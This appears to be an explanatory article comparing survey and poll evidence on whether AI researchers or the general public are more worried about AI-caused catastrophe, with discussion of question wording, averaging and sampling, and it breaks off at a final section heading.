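# Are AI researchers more alarmed about AI catastrophe than the general public?

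## The usual gap between experts and the public, and the claim that AI reverses it

Some of the people who build artificial intelligence (AI) believe that it could cause a vast disaster, possibly even human extinction. Since the mid-2010s, academics and pollsters have asked AI researchers and the public how likely, or how worrying, they find such an AI catastrophe. Commentators on the results often say that the researchers are more alarmed than the public, and that this makes AI unusual, because with most technologies the public worries more than the specialists do. Together, these two statements make up the reversal claim.

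Paul Graham, an essayist and co-founder of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote on Twitter on or before 1 April 2023 that AI differs from nuclear power or vaccines in that "people who understand it well worry more, on average, than people who don't". Zvi Mowshowitz (2023) quoted and endorsed the remark in *AI #6: Agents of Change*, a newsletter instalment of 6 April. He argued that people tend to grow more worried as they learn about AI, whereas the people most worried about other technologies know only a few sentences about them.

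Graham cited no figures. On 1 April a user of LessWrong, an online forum where the dangers of AI are often discussed, opened a thread called *Is this true?* (2023) asking for direct data on the claim. The few replies offered very little. One commenter cited a 2022 survey in which AI researchers gave extinction a median probability of 5% and a mean of 14%, and an American poll in which 12% of respondents expected advanced AI to turn out extremely badly. The commenter called the data very weak and saw no huge divergence in them. But the two sets of figures measure different things. The researchers' figures are averages of the probabilities that individuals stated, while the American figure is the share of people who chose the worst answer on a list, so a group could give extinction an average probability of 14% even if nobody in it expected extinction.

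The other replies were mostly personal impressions, and they conflicted. One commenter had friends outside the technology industry who readily accepted extinction as a real possibility, perhaps because they didn't work in AI and so took no offence at the idea. Another found the AI people they knew far more worried than everyone else, and the user who had started the thread asked where they had met the two groups. If someone knows AI researchers through LessWrong and other people through their family, that alone could make the researchers seem more worried.

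Mowshowitz also quoted Arram Sabeti, an investor in two companies working towards artificial general intelligence, who asked readers to imagine a new kind of nuclear reactor. In his example, half of nuclear engineers see at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad catastrophe. Sabeti took the proportions from a real poll of machine-learning researchers, but his comparison leaves out the public. If half of the public gave the same answer, there would be no difference between the groups.

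### Where the usual pattern comes from

The expert-lay gap is the difference between how risky experts and the general public judge the same thing to be. The belief that experts are less alarmed comes largely from psychometric risk research, which psychologists developed in the 1970s to find out what people mean when they call something risky. Respondents rate a list of hazards for overall riskiness, then rate the same hazards on particular qualities, such as whether people take on the danger voluntarily, how well scientists understand it, how many people a single accident could kill, and how much dread it inspires. Researchers then work out which qualities are associated with a high overall rating.

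The best-known result concerns nuclear power. *Perception of risk* (*Science*, 1987), by the psychologist Paul Slovic, reports how four groups of Americans had ranked 30 activities and technologies by risk. Members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, and a group of college students both ranked nuclear power first. Members of a business and service club ranked it eighth, and a small panel of risk-assessment specialists ranked it twentieth.

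Lay respondents gave low estimates of the deaths nuclear power causes in an average year, yet many still ranked it as the greatest risk, so ignorance of the death toll does not explain the gap. Their ratings followed dread and the potential for a single enormous accident, while the specialists' ratings stayed close to technical estimates of annual deaths. The two groups were largely using the word "risk" for different quantities. AI catastrophe has no annual death toll, so there is no equivalent of the measure that kept the specialists' ratings of nuclear power low, and the psychometric findings do not establish whether experts or the public would be more alarmed about AI.

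The specialists saw more risk than laypeople did in some hazards. They ranked X-rays seventh, for example, while the League of Women Voters ranked them twenty-second. *The perception gap* (Slovic, 2012) similarly reports that the public sees more danger than radiation experts do in nuclear power and nuclear waste, but less in medical X-rays and radon, a naturally occurring radioactive gas. So even within a single field of expertise, which group sees more danger depends on the hazard.

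Some researchers doubt that the early studies established much of a gap. *Differences in expert and lay judgements of risk* (Rowe and Wright, 2001) reviewed the nine empirical studies then available and found little evidence that experts judge risk differently from the public, or more accurately. The early studies had weak methods. In the later ones, the experts and lay respondents differed in social and demographic characteristics that are themselves correlated with risk judgements. Men, for example, commonly rate hazards lower than women do, so if a panel of engineers is mostly male and the comparison group is not, part of the apparent effect of expertise may be due to sex.

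The same objection applies to surveys of AI researchers. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a University College London survey with 4,260 usable responses, in which 81% of respondents described themselves as male and 71% held doctorates. If the usual sex difference holds for AI, such a sample should make researchers look calmer than the public. If researchers still appear more alarmed, the sample's make-up is unlikely to be the reason, though it could hide such a difference.

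The early evidence on accuracy was thinner still. Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2002), in *An empirical test of the relative validity of expert and lay judgements of risk*, could find only one previous study that had checked experts and lay people against true death rates. That study compared 15 experts of mixed backgrounds with members of the public who were easy to recruit, and the experts came closer to the true figures. However, mortality from common hazards is well recorded, and the same three researchers concluded in a review chapter, *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, that experts often give invalid probabilities where they lack background data or feedback on how things turned out. AI researchers have neither for AI catastrophe, so if they turn out to be more alarmed than the public, that alone will not show that they are nearer the truth.

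O'Donovan and colleagues still cite the received view, pointing to earlier surveys of emerging technologies in which the public saw higher risks and lower benefits than scientists did. They also draw on work in the sociology of technology which predicts that the people closest to a technology will be less certain about it than people one step removed, because they see doubts and failures that outsiders do not. That uncertainty could make specialists more worried than the public, but a researcher can be very unsure what AI will do without expecting it to do anything terrible.

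### Nanotechnology, a possible earlier reversal

Before AI, researchers had already reported a reversal of the usual gap for nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules. *Scientists worry about some risks more than the public* (Scheufele, Corley and colleagues, 2007) compares answers to identically worded questions from two national samples in the United States. The team interviewed 1,015 adults by telephone and surveyed 363 nanotechnology scientists and engineers by post. To find the scientists, they started from more than 90,000 publications and selected roughly 1,000 researchers in the United States whose work in the field other researchers had cited at least five times. This limited the sample to people with an established record in the field. About 31% of the public sample and 40% of the scientists responded.

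On most questions, the scientists were more optimistic than the public, as experts usually are. They expected more from nanotechnology in medicine and in cleaning up the environment. The public was more concerned about five of the seven risks: loss of privacy, use by terrorists, an arms race, lost jobs and self-replicating robots. The scientists were more concerned about the other two, pollution and new health problems.

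Scheufele and colleagues suggested that the scientists were more worried because they knew of a specific, technical reason for concern that had not reached the public. Scientists and regulators had been arguing for some time about how little research existed on the toxicity of nanomaterials, and campaign groups had lobbied federal agencies, but the press had paid little attention and most coverage was favourable. The researchers added that knowing this reason did not make the scientists right.

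Even this partial reversal did not appear everywhere. Earlier the same year, *Risks and nanotechnology* (Siegrist, Wiek and colleagues, 2007) reported that the public in Switzerland was more concerned than experts and industry. Its samples were much smaller, with 375 lay people and 46 experts who were not drawn at random, so the American comparison deserves more weight. But the American comparison is not a simple precedent for AI, because the scientists' extra worry was about the kind of harm that toxicologists can test for in a laboratory. Of the seven risks, self-replicating robots come closest to a machine-made catastrophe, and the public worried about them more than the researchers did. According to the US National Science Foundation (NSF), roughly one in ten members of the public saw them as a risk, compared with one in twenty researchers.

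A summary can easily lose that distinction. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's announcement, *Nanotech's health, environment impacts worry scientists*, opened with the risks that concerned scientists more. A reader who stopped there would have thought that nanotechnology worried scientists more than it worried the public, although the opposite was closer to the truth across the whole list of risks.

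### What the reversal claim assumes

Graham's single sentence, with its contrast between AI and other technologies, runs together three premises that can be true or false independently of one another:

- AI researchers are more alarmed about AI catastrophe than the public is.
- For other technologies the order is the opposite, with the public more alarmed than the specialists.
- Among people generally, a better understanding of AI brings more worry about it.

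The premise that experts worry less than the public about other technologies is fairly well supported as a rough tendency, but not as a rule. It holds for nuclear power and most of the nanotechnology questions, but not for X-rays or radon. Rowe and Wright also found serious faults in the literature behind it. Anyone who calls AI an exception therefore has to say which technologies, and which of their risks, they are comparing it with.

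The premise about researchers is separate from the premise about understanding. The two are easy to confuse because researchers understand AI better than most people, but researchers could be more alarmed than the public for reasons unrelated to what they know. For example, a commenter in the LessWrong thread suggested that some people went into machine learning because they had already read about AI catastrophe on that forum, so their worry came before their expertise. The commenter wanted a control group of researchers who had reached the same conclusion without that influence.

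Selection can also work the other way. Mowshowitz pointed out that a person who was maximally worried about large AI models would be unlikely to build one, and that anyone who built one despite such fears would have reasons to keep quiet, such as avoiding charges of hypocrisy or harm to their own project. He named the staff of the AI company Anthropic as a counterexample, since he knew of several people who had joined because they were worried. Because selection can work in both directions, one cannot determine how knowledge affects worry just by comparing researchers with the public. One would need to compare people who differ in how much they know about AI but are otherwise alike. Such evidence could support the premise about understanding even if researchers as a group proved calmer than the public.

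### What "alarmed" can mean

Surveys measure alarm about AI in at least three ways. Some measure overall attitude, usually by asking whether AI will do more good than harm. Others ask people to name a main worry. A third kind asks for the probability, from 0 to 100%, of a defined disaster.

The same person can seem alarmed or unalarmed about AI depending on whether she is asked about her overall attitude, her main worry or the probability of extinction. Suppose an interviewer puts all three questions to Marta, a computer scientist who works on medical imaging. She says without hesitation that AI's benefits will outweigh its risks, thinking of the tumours her software finds. She says her main worry is faked videos at election time. But she puts the chance that AI will cause human extinction at 10%. Her first two answers suggest an optimist who worries more about other things, yet a one-in-ten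 chance that everybody dies is, on its face, an extremely alarming thing to believe.

Marta's answers are consistent. She thinks the good outcome is nine times as likely as the terrible one, and she worries more from day to day about faked videos because they already exist. Her neighbour might dislike everything about AI, fear for his job, and put the chance of extinction at zero, so which of them is "more alarmed" depends on the question asked.

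The concern people report also depends on whether the question names the danger. If the interviewer had asked Marta how concerned she was that AI might end the human race, she could well have answered "somewhat concerned". That would be prompted concern. Her remark about faked videos was unprompted concern, since nobody had suggested the topic to her. Comparing a poll that prompts the public with a survey that leaves researchers to volunteer their worries would make the public look more alarmed, even if the two groups held identical views.

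O'Donovan and colleagues kept these measures separate. They asked respondents one question about the balance of risks and benefits and an open-ended question about their greatest worry. They avoided asking for probabilities of catastrophe, which in their view hide the uncertainty and diversity of opinion among researchers. The objection has some force, since a single number doesn't show how unsure the respondent is. But the reversal claim is usually about how likely disaster is, and it can't be checked directly without probabilities.

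### Averages, and the main surveys

Most people give low probabilities of AI catastrophe and a few give very high ones, so it matters whether a researcher reports the mean or the median. Suppose seven people put the probability of extinction at 0%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 60%. The median, or middle answer, is 5%. The mean, which is the sum divided by the number of people, is 14%. If the most worried person moves from 60% to 95%, the mean rises to 19% and the median stays at 5%.

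Both averages are valid. The median describes a typical respondent, while the mean reflects how extreme the highest and lowest answers are. But comparing one group's mean with the other group's median is misleading, because two groups with the same seven answers would appear to differ almost threefold.

Three research projects supply most of the probabilities in this debate:

- The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 among authors at leading AI conferences and journals. The thread's figures for researchers came from the 2022 round.
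- The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) of 2022, which collected forecasts from experts and from superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate short-term forecasts. A survey of the public accompanied it.
- The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose organisers have put the same AI forecasting questions to experts, superforecasters and the public since 2025.

The outcomes in these projects also differ. AI Impacts asked researchers about human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", which includes a future in which people survive but permanently lose control of their affairs to machines. In the forecasting studies, a catastrophe means the death of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period, so a takeover without deaths would not count. An AI-made plague that killed a billion people would meet that definition, but it would not fit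 the AI Impacts wording if the survivors recovered.

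## Whether AI is expected to do more good than harm

AI researchers are much calmer than the public when pollsters ask about AI in general, without naming a particular disaster. In 2024 the Pew Research Center put many of the same questions to 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts living in the United States, whom it found through AI conference programmes (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025, *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*). The public answered in August and the experts between August and October, so the two groups had seen much the same news.

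| Answer | AI experts | US public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |
| More concerned than excited | 15% | 51% |
| AI will benefit me personally | 76% | 24% |
| AI will harm me personally | 15% | 43% |
| Highly concerned about job loss | 25% | 56% |
| Highly concerned about less connection between people | 37% | 57% |
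| Highly concerned about biased decisions | 55% | 55% |
| Highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information | 70% | 66% |

These answers would refute the reversal claim if it meant that experts feel worse about AI overall. The public was more than three times as likely as the experts to be more concerned than excited about AI, and less than a third as likely to expect it to have a positive effect on the country.

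The gap is much smaller for some specific harms. Experts were as concerned as the public about bias and slightly more concerned about inaccurate information. Majorities of both groups also worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much.

As with nanotechnology, which group was more pessimistic depended on the outcome in question. Experts were more likely than the public to expect AI to leave fewer jobs for truck drivers within 20 years (62% against 33%), but less likely to expect fewer jobs overall (39% against 64%).

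Most of the experts Pew surveyed were men, but its figures suggest that this explains at most part of their greater optimism about AI. Among the experts, 63% of men and 36% of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States, compared with 22% of men and 12% of women in the general public. Even the female experts were more optimistic than men in the general public. Education and income might still explain some of the gap between experts and the public.

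Part of the gap may also come from what each group stands to gain. Three-quarters of the experts expected AI to benefit them personally. A machine-learning engineer can expect AI to help her career, while an illustrator may expect to lose work. Their job prospects give them good reason to disagree about whether to welcome AI, but not about human extinction, which would kill both of them.

None of the specific worries that McClain and colleagues highlight is about catastrophe. They report that 55% of the public and 57% of experts wanted more control over AI in their own lives, which is different from humanity's ability to control AI. Pew Research Center's *Public and expert predictions for AI's next 20 years* includes a more relevant question, how likely AI is to think on its own, and the two groups' answers were far apart. But an AI could think on its own and still do what its owners wanted,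 so this difference does not show which group was more afraid of disaster.

### Similar fears, different hopes

The University College London survey of researchers from 92 countries found a similar difference in overall attitude. Of these researchers, 9% thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% of the British public in a 2023 survey by the UK's Office for National Statistics. According to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025), 54% of the researchers saw more benefits than risks and 33% saw a rough balance. Those two answers together account for 87% of researchers and 57% of the public.

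O'Donovan and colleagues caution against reading this comparison too precisely, because it compares researchers from around the world with people in one country. However, they found no substantial differences on the major issues between UK-based researchers and the rest. People without an opinion do not seem to explain the gap either. About 15% of the public gave none of the three answers, compared with 4% of researchers. Excluding them raises the share of the public who thought the risks were greater to about a third, while the researchers' share stays at 9%.

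The two groups differed most over benefits. When asked how AI could improve people's lives, 36% of the British public said they did not think it could, compared with fewer than 1% of researchers. When asked how AI could make people's lives worse, both groups' three most common choices from a list were disinformation (chosen by 77% of researchers), the use of personal data without consent (65%) and cybercrime (59%). The fourth most common choice was worse customer service among the public and reduced social interaction among researchers.

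A shared ranking does not show that the groups are equally worried, since both can rank the same risk first but fear it to different degrees. The question also asked how AI "could" have a negative impact, so a researcher who thought cybercrime a minor nuisance and one who thought it would ruin the banks would both have ticked the box.

Asking whether risks outweigh benefits also fails to distinguish people who expect little of either from people who expect a lot of both. Luye Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard addressed this by measuring the two separately in *AI scientists' and lay publics' views of AI's social impacts* (2025). Bao's doctoral dissertation, *Scientists’ Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), describes an earlier version of the analysis. AI scientists at American institutions rated how likely AI was to bring about each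 of ten outcomes, from 1 ("not at all likely") to 7 ("certain"). Five were benefits, such as better health and a stronger economy, and five were risks, such as lost jobs and greater inequality. Bao then used latent class analysis, a statistical method, to group people with similar patterns of answers.

O'Donovan and colleagues quote the shares from the 2025 article:

| Group | Typical view | AI scientists | Public |
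|---|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent | High risks, high benefits | 40.9% | 21.2% |
| Positive | Low risks, high benefits | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| Sceptical | High risks, low benefits | 9.5% | 25.3% |
| Ambiguous | Middling risks and benefits | 28.8% | 45.9% |
| Indifferent | Low risks, low benefits | 0.2% | 3.1% |

The ambivalent and sceptical groups, which both see high risks, together make up similar shares of the scientists (50%) and the public (47%). The ambivalent and positive groups, which both see high benefits, together make up 62% of the scientists but only 26% of the public. The scientists look more favourable to AI almost entirely because they expect more good from it, rather than less harm.

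The average ratings in the dissertation follow the same pattern. The scientists rated all five benefits as more likely than the public did. The largest difference was over the economy, where the scientists averaged 5.2 and the public 3.7. The two groups' averages for each of the five risks were within 0.3 points of each other, and both groups averaged 4.6 for the threat to personal liberties.

The public's ratings in Bao's dissertation date from early 2020 and the scientists' from spring 2022, and Bao acknowledges that public opinion might have changed in between. It still seemed unsettled in October 2025, when University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) researchers surveyed 2,519 American adults and again found that people saw both risks and benefits. A more serious limitation here is that the ten outcomes, which Bao chose from those the media often mentioned, did not include a catastrophe. The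 closest was the chance that AI would "change what it means to be human", which the public rated as slightly more likely than the scientists did.

Bao's dissertation also includes a test of whether scientists who saw greater benefits in AI saw smaller risks. After controlling for age, sex, politics, news habits and field of research, Bao found almost no relationship between perceived benefits and perceived risks, with a standardised coefficient of −0.04, where 0 would mean no relationship. If the same holds for catastrophe, the experts' optimism in the Pew survey is a poor guide to how likely they think disaster is.

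### How fast AI should develop

Views on the speed of AI development also suggest that the public is more worried. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September 2026 poll of 2,140 American adults by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. 64% said AI was developing too quickly in the United States, and 8% said too slowly. Among Democrats, 76% said too quickly, as did 54% of Republicans. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 27% thought the speed was about right.

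In the same poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. People can give this high priority without expecting control to fail, just as most people would say it is extremely important to prevent plane crashes but still fly.

Researchers were more divided about the speed of AI progress. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round of ESPAI, in which AI Impacts asked what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic for humanity's future. About 35% chose a slower rate than the current one, 27% the current rate and 38% a faster one. Only 5% chose "much slower", while 16% chose "much faster".

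In the London survey, according to Tech Brew, four in ten researchers disagreed that AI should be developed as quickly as possible, and 29% agreed. Researchers may look more cautious here than in ESPAI because the statement was more extreme, and even someone happy with the current speed could reject "as quickly as possible". Anyone who wanted AI to slow down should also have rejected it, so four in ten is probably close to the upper limit on the share who favoured a slowdown. Together, the surveys suggest that somewhat over a third of researchers wanted slower progress.

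That is far below 64%, but the difference probably reflects timing as well as expertise. The researchers answered in autumn 2023 and summer 2024, and the public in September 2026. Ortutay and Sanders write that by then even leaders of companies building the most advanced models were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. If researchers had also become more worried, the gap in 2026 would be smaller than the difference between these figures.

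How fast a person wants AI to progress also doesn't show how much disaster they expect. People may want AI to slow down because of job losses, or to speed up alongside more safety work. In ESPAI, 70% of respondents thought society should give AI safety research a higher priority than it did, although more respondents preferred faster progress than slower.

AI Impacts asked 671 AI researchers how far people's concerns about future AI risks came from misunderstandings of AI research, and about 55% answered "almost entirely" or "to a large extent". This doesn't show that the concerns are mistaken, and the question didn't specify whose concerns it meant. But the result fits poorly with Graham's contrast between people who understand AI and people who don't, because most of these researchers apparently believed that people would worry less if they understood AI research better.

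### Why optimists can still fear catastrophe

The broad form of the reversal claim is wrong. On this measure, specialists are more hopeful about AI than the public, which fits the usual pattern. Expectations about AI's overall good and harm cannot settle the narrower claim about catastrophe.

If most researchers resembled Marta, the hopeful computer scientist who put the chance of extinction at 10%, and most of the public resembled her gloomy neighbour, who put it at zero, the researchers would look calmer in every survey of general attitudes. If the two groups then swapped their probabilities of extinction but kept their other expectations, their answers to the general question might not change.

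Some respondents who take extinction seriously still call AI good on balance, because they judge it by the outcome they think most likely. In ESPAI, 68% of researchers thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, were more likely than bad ones. Nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction. Other respondents may decide that even a 10% chance of extinction outweighs large gains in medicine and wealth, and so not call AI good on balance.

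Pew's main question also covered only the next 20 years. A researcher who feared AI in the 2060s could sincerely predict a positive effect on the United States up to 2044. Since 56% of the experts expected a positive effect, it is unlikely that most of them think a disaster is probable within those 20 years. But the results don't show whether the typical expert thinks the chance of disaster is 10% or one in a million.

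Averaging over many topics makes views on catastrophe even harder to discern. PsyPost's *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future* describes a study in which experts and members of the public each rated a random selection from 71 scenarios for the coming decade, including self-driving cars, automated tutors and machines destroying humanity. The experts were more optimistic overall, but even a large disagreement about the destruction of humanity would hardly change an average that also covers 70 other scenarios.

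The London survey suggests that great hopes for AI and fears of catastrophe may have a common source. Half of its respondents thought that artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine that matches people at most tasks, was inevitable. These researchers were more likely than the others to favour fast development and to see more benefits than risks, but also more likely to name existential risk or the difficulty of controlling AI as their greatest worry. A researcher who expects AI to match or surpass people has more reason to expect either a cure for cancer or human extinction from it than one who expects it to remain a modest tool.

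## Worry about human extinction, prompted and unprompted

Few AI researchers or members of the public mention human extinction caused by AI when asked to name a worry themselves, but large shares of the public say they are concerned about it when a pollster brings it up.

### What researchers volunteer

The London survey of summer 2024 offers the most direct evidence of what researchers worry about unprompted. O'Donovan and colleagues asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and let respondents answer in their own words. One team member drafted categories from a tenth of the 3,718 answers. The team then refined the categories and sorted all the answers by hand, assigning each to up to three.

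Researchers most often named malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and lost jobs (7.1%) as their main worry. Existential risk came sixteenth, at 3.4%, or about 126 answers, behind hype about AI (5.1%). The team used this category for fears that advanced AI could cause catastrophic or irreversible harm, and gave "Rogue AI taking over, human extinction" as an example.

The 3.4% depends partly on where the coders drew the line. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, describes having done most of the coding and acknowledges that subjective judgement shaped the categories. Karanam adds that a larger group worried about the control or "alignment" of future AI, meaning whether its goals will match what people want. Four other codes could contain fears close to existential risk:

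| Code | Share of answers | What the team put under it |
|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | 3.4% | Catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% | Keeping AI in line with human values and under human control |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% | The development of superintelligent or sentient systems |
| Safety | 1.6% | Unspecified fears that AI is unsafe |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% | People losing agency or meaning through automation |

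These add up to 12.0%, but an answer could receive more than one code, so the share of answers with at least one of the five is somewhere between 4.0%, the share for alignment and control alone, and 12.0%. For example, if a researcher wrote that superintelligent machines would escape human control and kill everyone, that answer could have received three of the codes and been counted three times in the total. Overlaps must have been common in the survey as a whole, because the shares for all the codes add up to about 137%, or roughly 1.4 codes per answer.

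Even within that range, many of the answers were not about extinction. One that the team filed under advanced AI said only that "the most interesting one is AGI" (artificial general intelligence). But if a researcher feared that terrorists would use AI to engineer a plague, the team would probably have filed that answer under malicious use, which is outside the five codes. So 12% is a reasonable upper limit for worries about AI itself getting out of control, but not for all worries about AI that could cause mass deaths.

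Even among researchers who thought artificial general intelligence was inevitable, only 5% named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who did not think so. Karanam reports that the share naming existential risk was about the same in universities and industry, so the low figure does not seem to result from the survey's large number of academics.

### What the public volunteers

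In most open-ended surveys of the public, respondents name possible causes of human extinction. O'Donovan and colleagues instead asked about AI and let respondents choose the harm. Both approaches leave respondents to link AI to extinction themselves, but they measure different things.

In the summer of 2024, the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to fill three blank spaces with the things "most likely to lead to the extinction of humanity in the next 100 years". An AI model sorted the answers into categories, and staff checked its work. After weighting the sample to match the British adult population, Rethink Priorities estimated that 9% of adults would list AI. More would list climate change (58%), nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction (42%), pandemics (37%), and an asteroid or some other cosmic event (25%). People with more education were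 no more likely to mention AI than people with less.

More people choose AI when they see it on a list. Rethink Priorities compared its result with a 2023 YouGov poll in which about 17% of the British public picked AI from a list of possible causes, again with a maximum of three choices. The difference is more striking because people in the open-ended survey usually gave three answers, while those choosing from the list averaged about two. That should have raised the open-ended figures, as it apparently did for climate change (58% in the open-ended survey against 38% from the list). Rethink Priorities suggests that people may not think of AI unaided but find it plausible once they see it. Or they may think of it but leave it out for fear of looking silly, which matters less when a pollster's list makes it seem a respectable answer.

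The result in the United States was similar. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports an August 2025 poll of 1,128 adult citizens, who could choose up to three items from a list as "the most likely to cause human extinction". Robots or AI came fifth with 16%, just ahead of volcanoes and tsunamis (15%) and far behind nuclear war (55%).

Allowing only one choice lowers the figure further. Rethink Priorities (2023) polled 2,444 American adults in April of that year and estimated that 4% of the population would pick AI as the most likely cause of extinction, fewer than would pick any of the other four specific threats listed. Its single-answer format makes it the closest match to the London question in that respect, and the two percentages are nearly the same. The similarity is a coincidence, though, because the American respondents chose between AI and threats such as nuclear war and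 climate change, while the London respondents chose between extinction and concerns such as misinformation and unemployment.

Unprompted awareness has probably grown since these surveys. The Existential Risk Observatory, a group concerned with public awareness of extinction risks, has repeatedly asked Americans to name three events, starting with the most probable, that "could potentially cause human extinction within the next 100 years". It counts respondents as aware of the risk from AI if they list AI, robots or computers. The share counted as aware rose from 7% in December 2022 to 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in its latest survey.

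With 300 respondents, the latest figure has a margin of sampling error of about five percentage points either way, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole rise. The Observatory calls its method rough. It recruits people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and some give careless or contradictory answers. It trusts the upward trend more than the 24% figure. A reader of its results also pointed out that little can be inferred about probability from someone's top three, since a person who thinks extinction almost impossible may still list AI as the third most likely cause.

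*How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) provides a closer public counterpart to the London question. In June 2025, Pew Research Center asked 5,023 American adults to rate AI's risks for society, and 57% rated them high or very high. Pew then asked this group to give their main reason in their own words. The four most common reasons were the erosion of human skills and relationships (27%), AI's effect on accurate information (18%), doubts about people's ability to control AI (17%) and its use for crime or other bad purposes (11%). Extinction was not among these four.

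The 17% who gave control as a reason amount to about 10% of all adults. That is more than the 4.0% of London researchers whose answers fell under alignment and control, but the categories differ. Kennedy and colleagues illustrate this reason with a respondent who worried that regulation would lag behind the technology. The London team coded regulation separately, and that code had another 4.0%. Together, the two London codes cover at most 8% of researchers, so the apparent gap may come mainly from how the two teams sorted the answers. Unlike the London team, Pew also asked its question about high risks only of people who had already rated the risks as high. These open answers do not show that either group is clearly more preoccupied with losing control of AI.

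### What the public says when pollsters name the danger

On 3 April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". Of these, 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned. The combined 46% is more than ten times the share who picked AI as the most likely cause of extinction in the Rethink Priorities poll later that month.

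Critics objected that earlier questions in the poll could have frightened people. Before asking about extinction, YouGov had asked whether AI would overtake human intelligence and whether respondents supported a pause in some AI development, quoting an open letter that warned of "profound risks to society and humanity". So a few days later YouGov ran a second poll, of 1,000 adult citizens, without those questions at the start. It also listed AI among nine possible causes of extinction and let people answer that AI could not possibly end the human race, which one in ten did. The total share who were concerned was again 46%, so the earlier questions do not seem to have produced the result.

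The second poll also asked how likely each cause was to end the human race, which makes it possible to compare concern with perceived likelihood:

| Possible cause of extinction | At least somewhat likely | At least somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 70% | 66% |
| World war | 67% | 66% |
| An act of God | 62% | 42% |
| AI | 44% | 46% |
| A global inability to have children | 36% | 31% |
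| An alien invasion | 25% | 25% |

AI ranked fifth of the nine for concern, after nuclear weapons, world war, pandemics and climate change. A quarter of Americans said an alien invasion was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but in YouGov's 2025 poll only 2% chose it among the three most likely causes. Respondents can call every danger on the list "somewhat likely", but choosing three makes them decide which ones they take most seriously. The other "somewhat likely" answers therefore need to be read with caution.

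Naming a particular cause also seems to increase concern. Before mentioning any causes, YouGov asked people how concerned they were about the end of the human race, and 43% were at least somewhat concerned. Then 66% said they were concerned about nuclear weapons ending it. Taken literally, these answers are inconsistent, because anyone concerned about extinction by nuclear weapons is concerned about extinction. YouGov compares this to the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to judge a specific story more probable than the general event that includes it. People may instead have heard "nuclear weapons" and answered a simpler question about whether nuclear weapons worried them. If so, some of those who said they were concerned about extinction by AI were probably expressing a general dislike of AI.

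By September 2026, prompted concern appeared higher. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of American adults were very concerned (38%) or somewhat concerned (35%) that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", while 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) describes a Politico poll of more than 2,000 adults from the same month. About two-thirds saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 17% were "almost certain", and 22% saw a very small risk or none.

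Both polls followed a burst of alarming news. Landymore writes that an Anthropic researcher had resigned the week before, accusing the company of gambling with people's lives, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had urged leading AI companies to cooperate on slowing development. Quinnipiac mentions recent warnings about rogue AI agents. This news may explain part of the increase since 2023, and the softer wording of the Quinnipiac question may explain another part. A danger can threaten human survival without ending the human race, and respondents can say that something "could potentially" happen without thinking it likely.

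Politics may have contributed too. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of American liberals were concerned about AI ending humanity in 2023, and 61% were by September 2026. The share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. Both groups lived through the same advances in AI, so those advances alone cannot explain why only liberals became more concerned.

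### Whether people closer to AI are more concerned

One premise behind Graham's remark is that familiarity with AI brings more worry, and the polls contain some clues about whether it does. In YouGov's second 2023 poll, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used them. The two groups were almost equally concerned about nuclear weapons, at 70% and 69%, so frequent users were not simply more anxious about everything.

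But 60% of adults under 30 were also concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. If younger people also used AI more, age could account for much of the difference in concern between users and non-users. Using a chatbot is also a poor test of whether someone understands AI.

In a 2026 YouGov survey, 41% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that "a technology" would cause the end of the human race, compared with 43% of those who had ever worked in the technology industry. This is little evidence about AI researchers, because few people in that industry do AI research and the question did not mention AI. Still, the survey provides no evidence that working with technology makes people much more afraid of it.

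### Why 3% does not mean researchers think extinction unlikely

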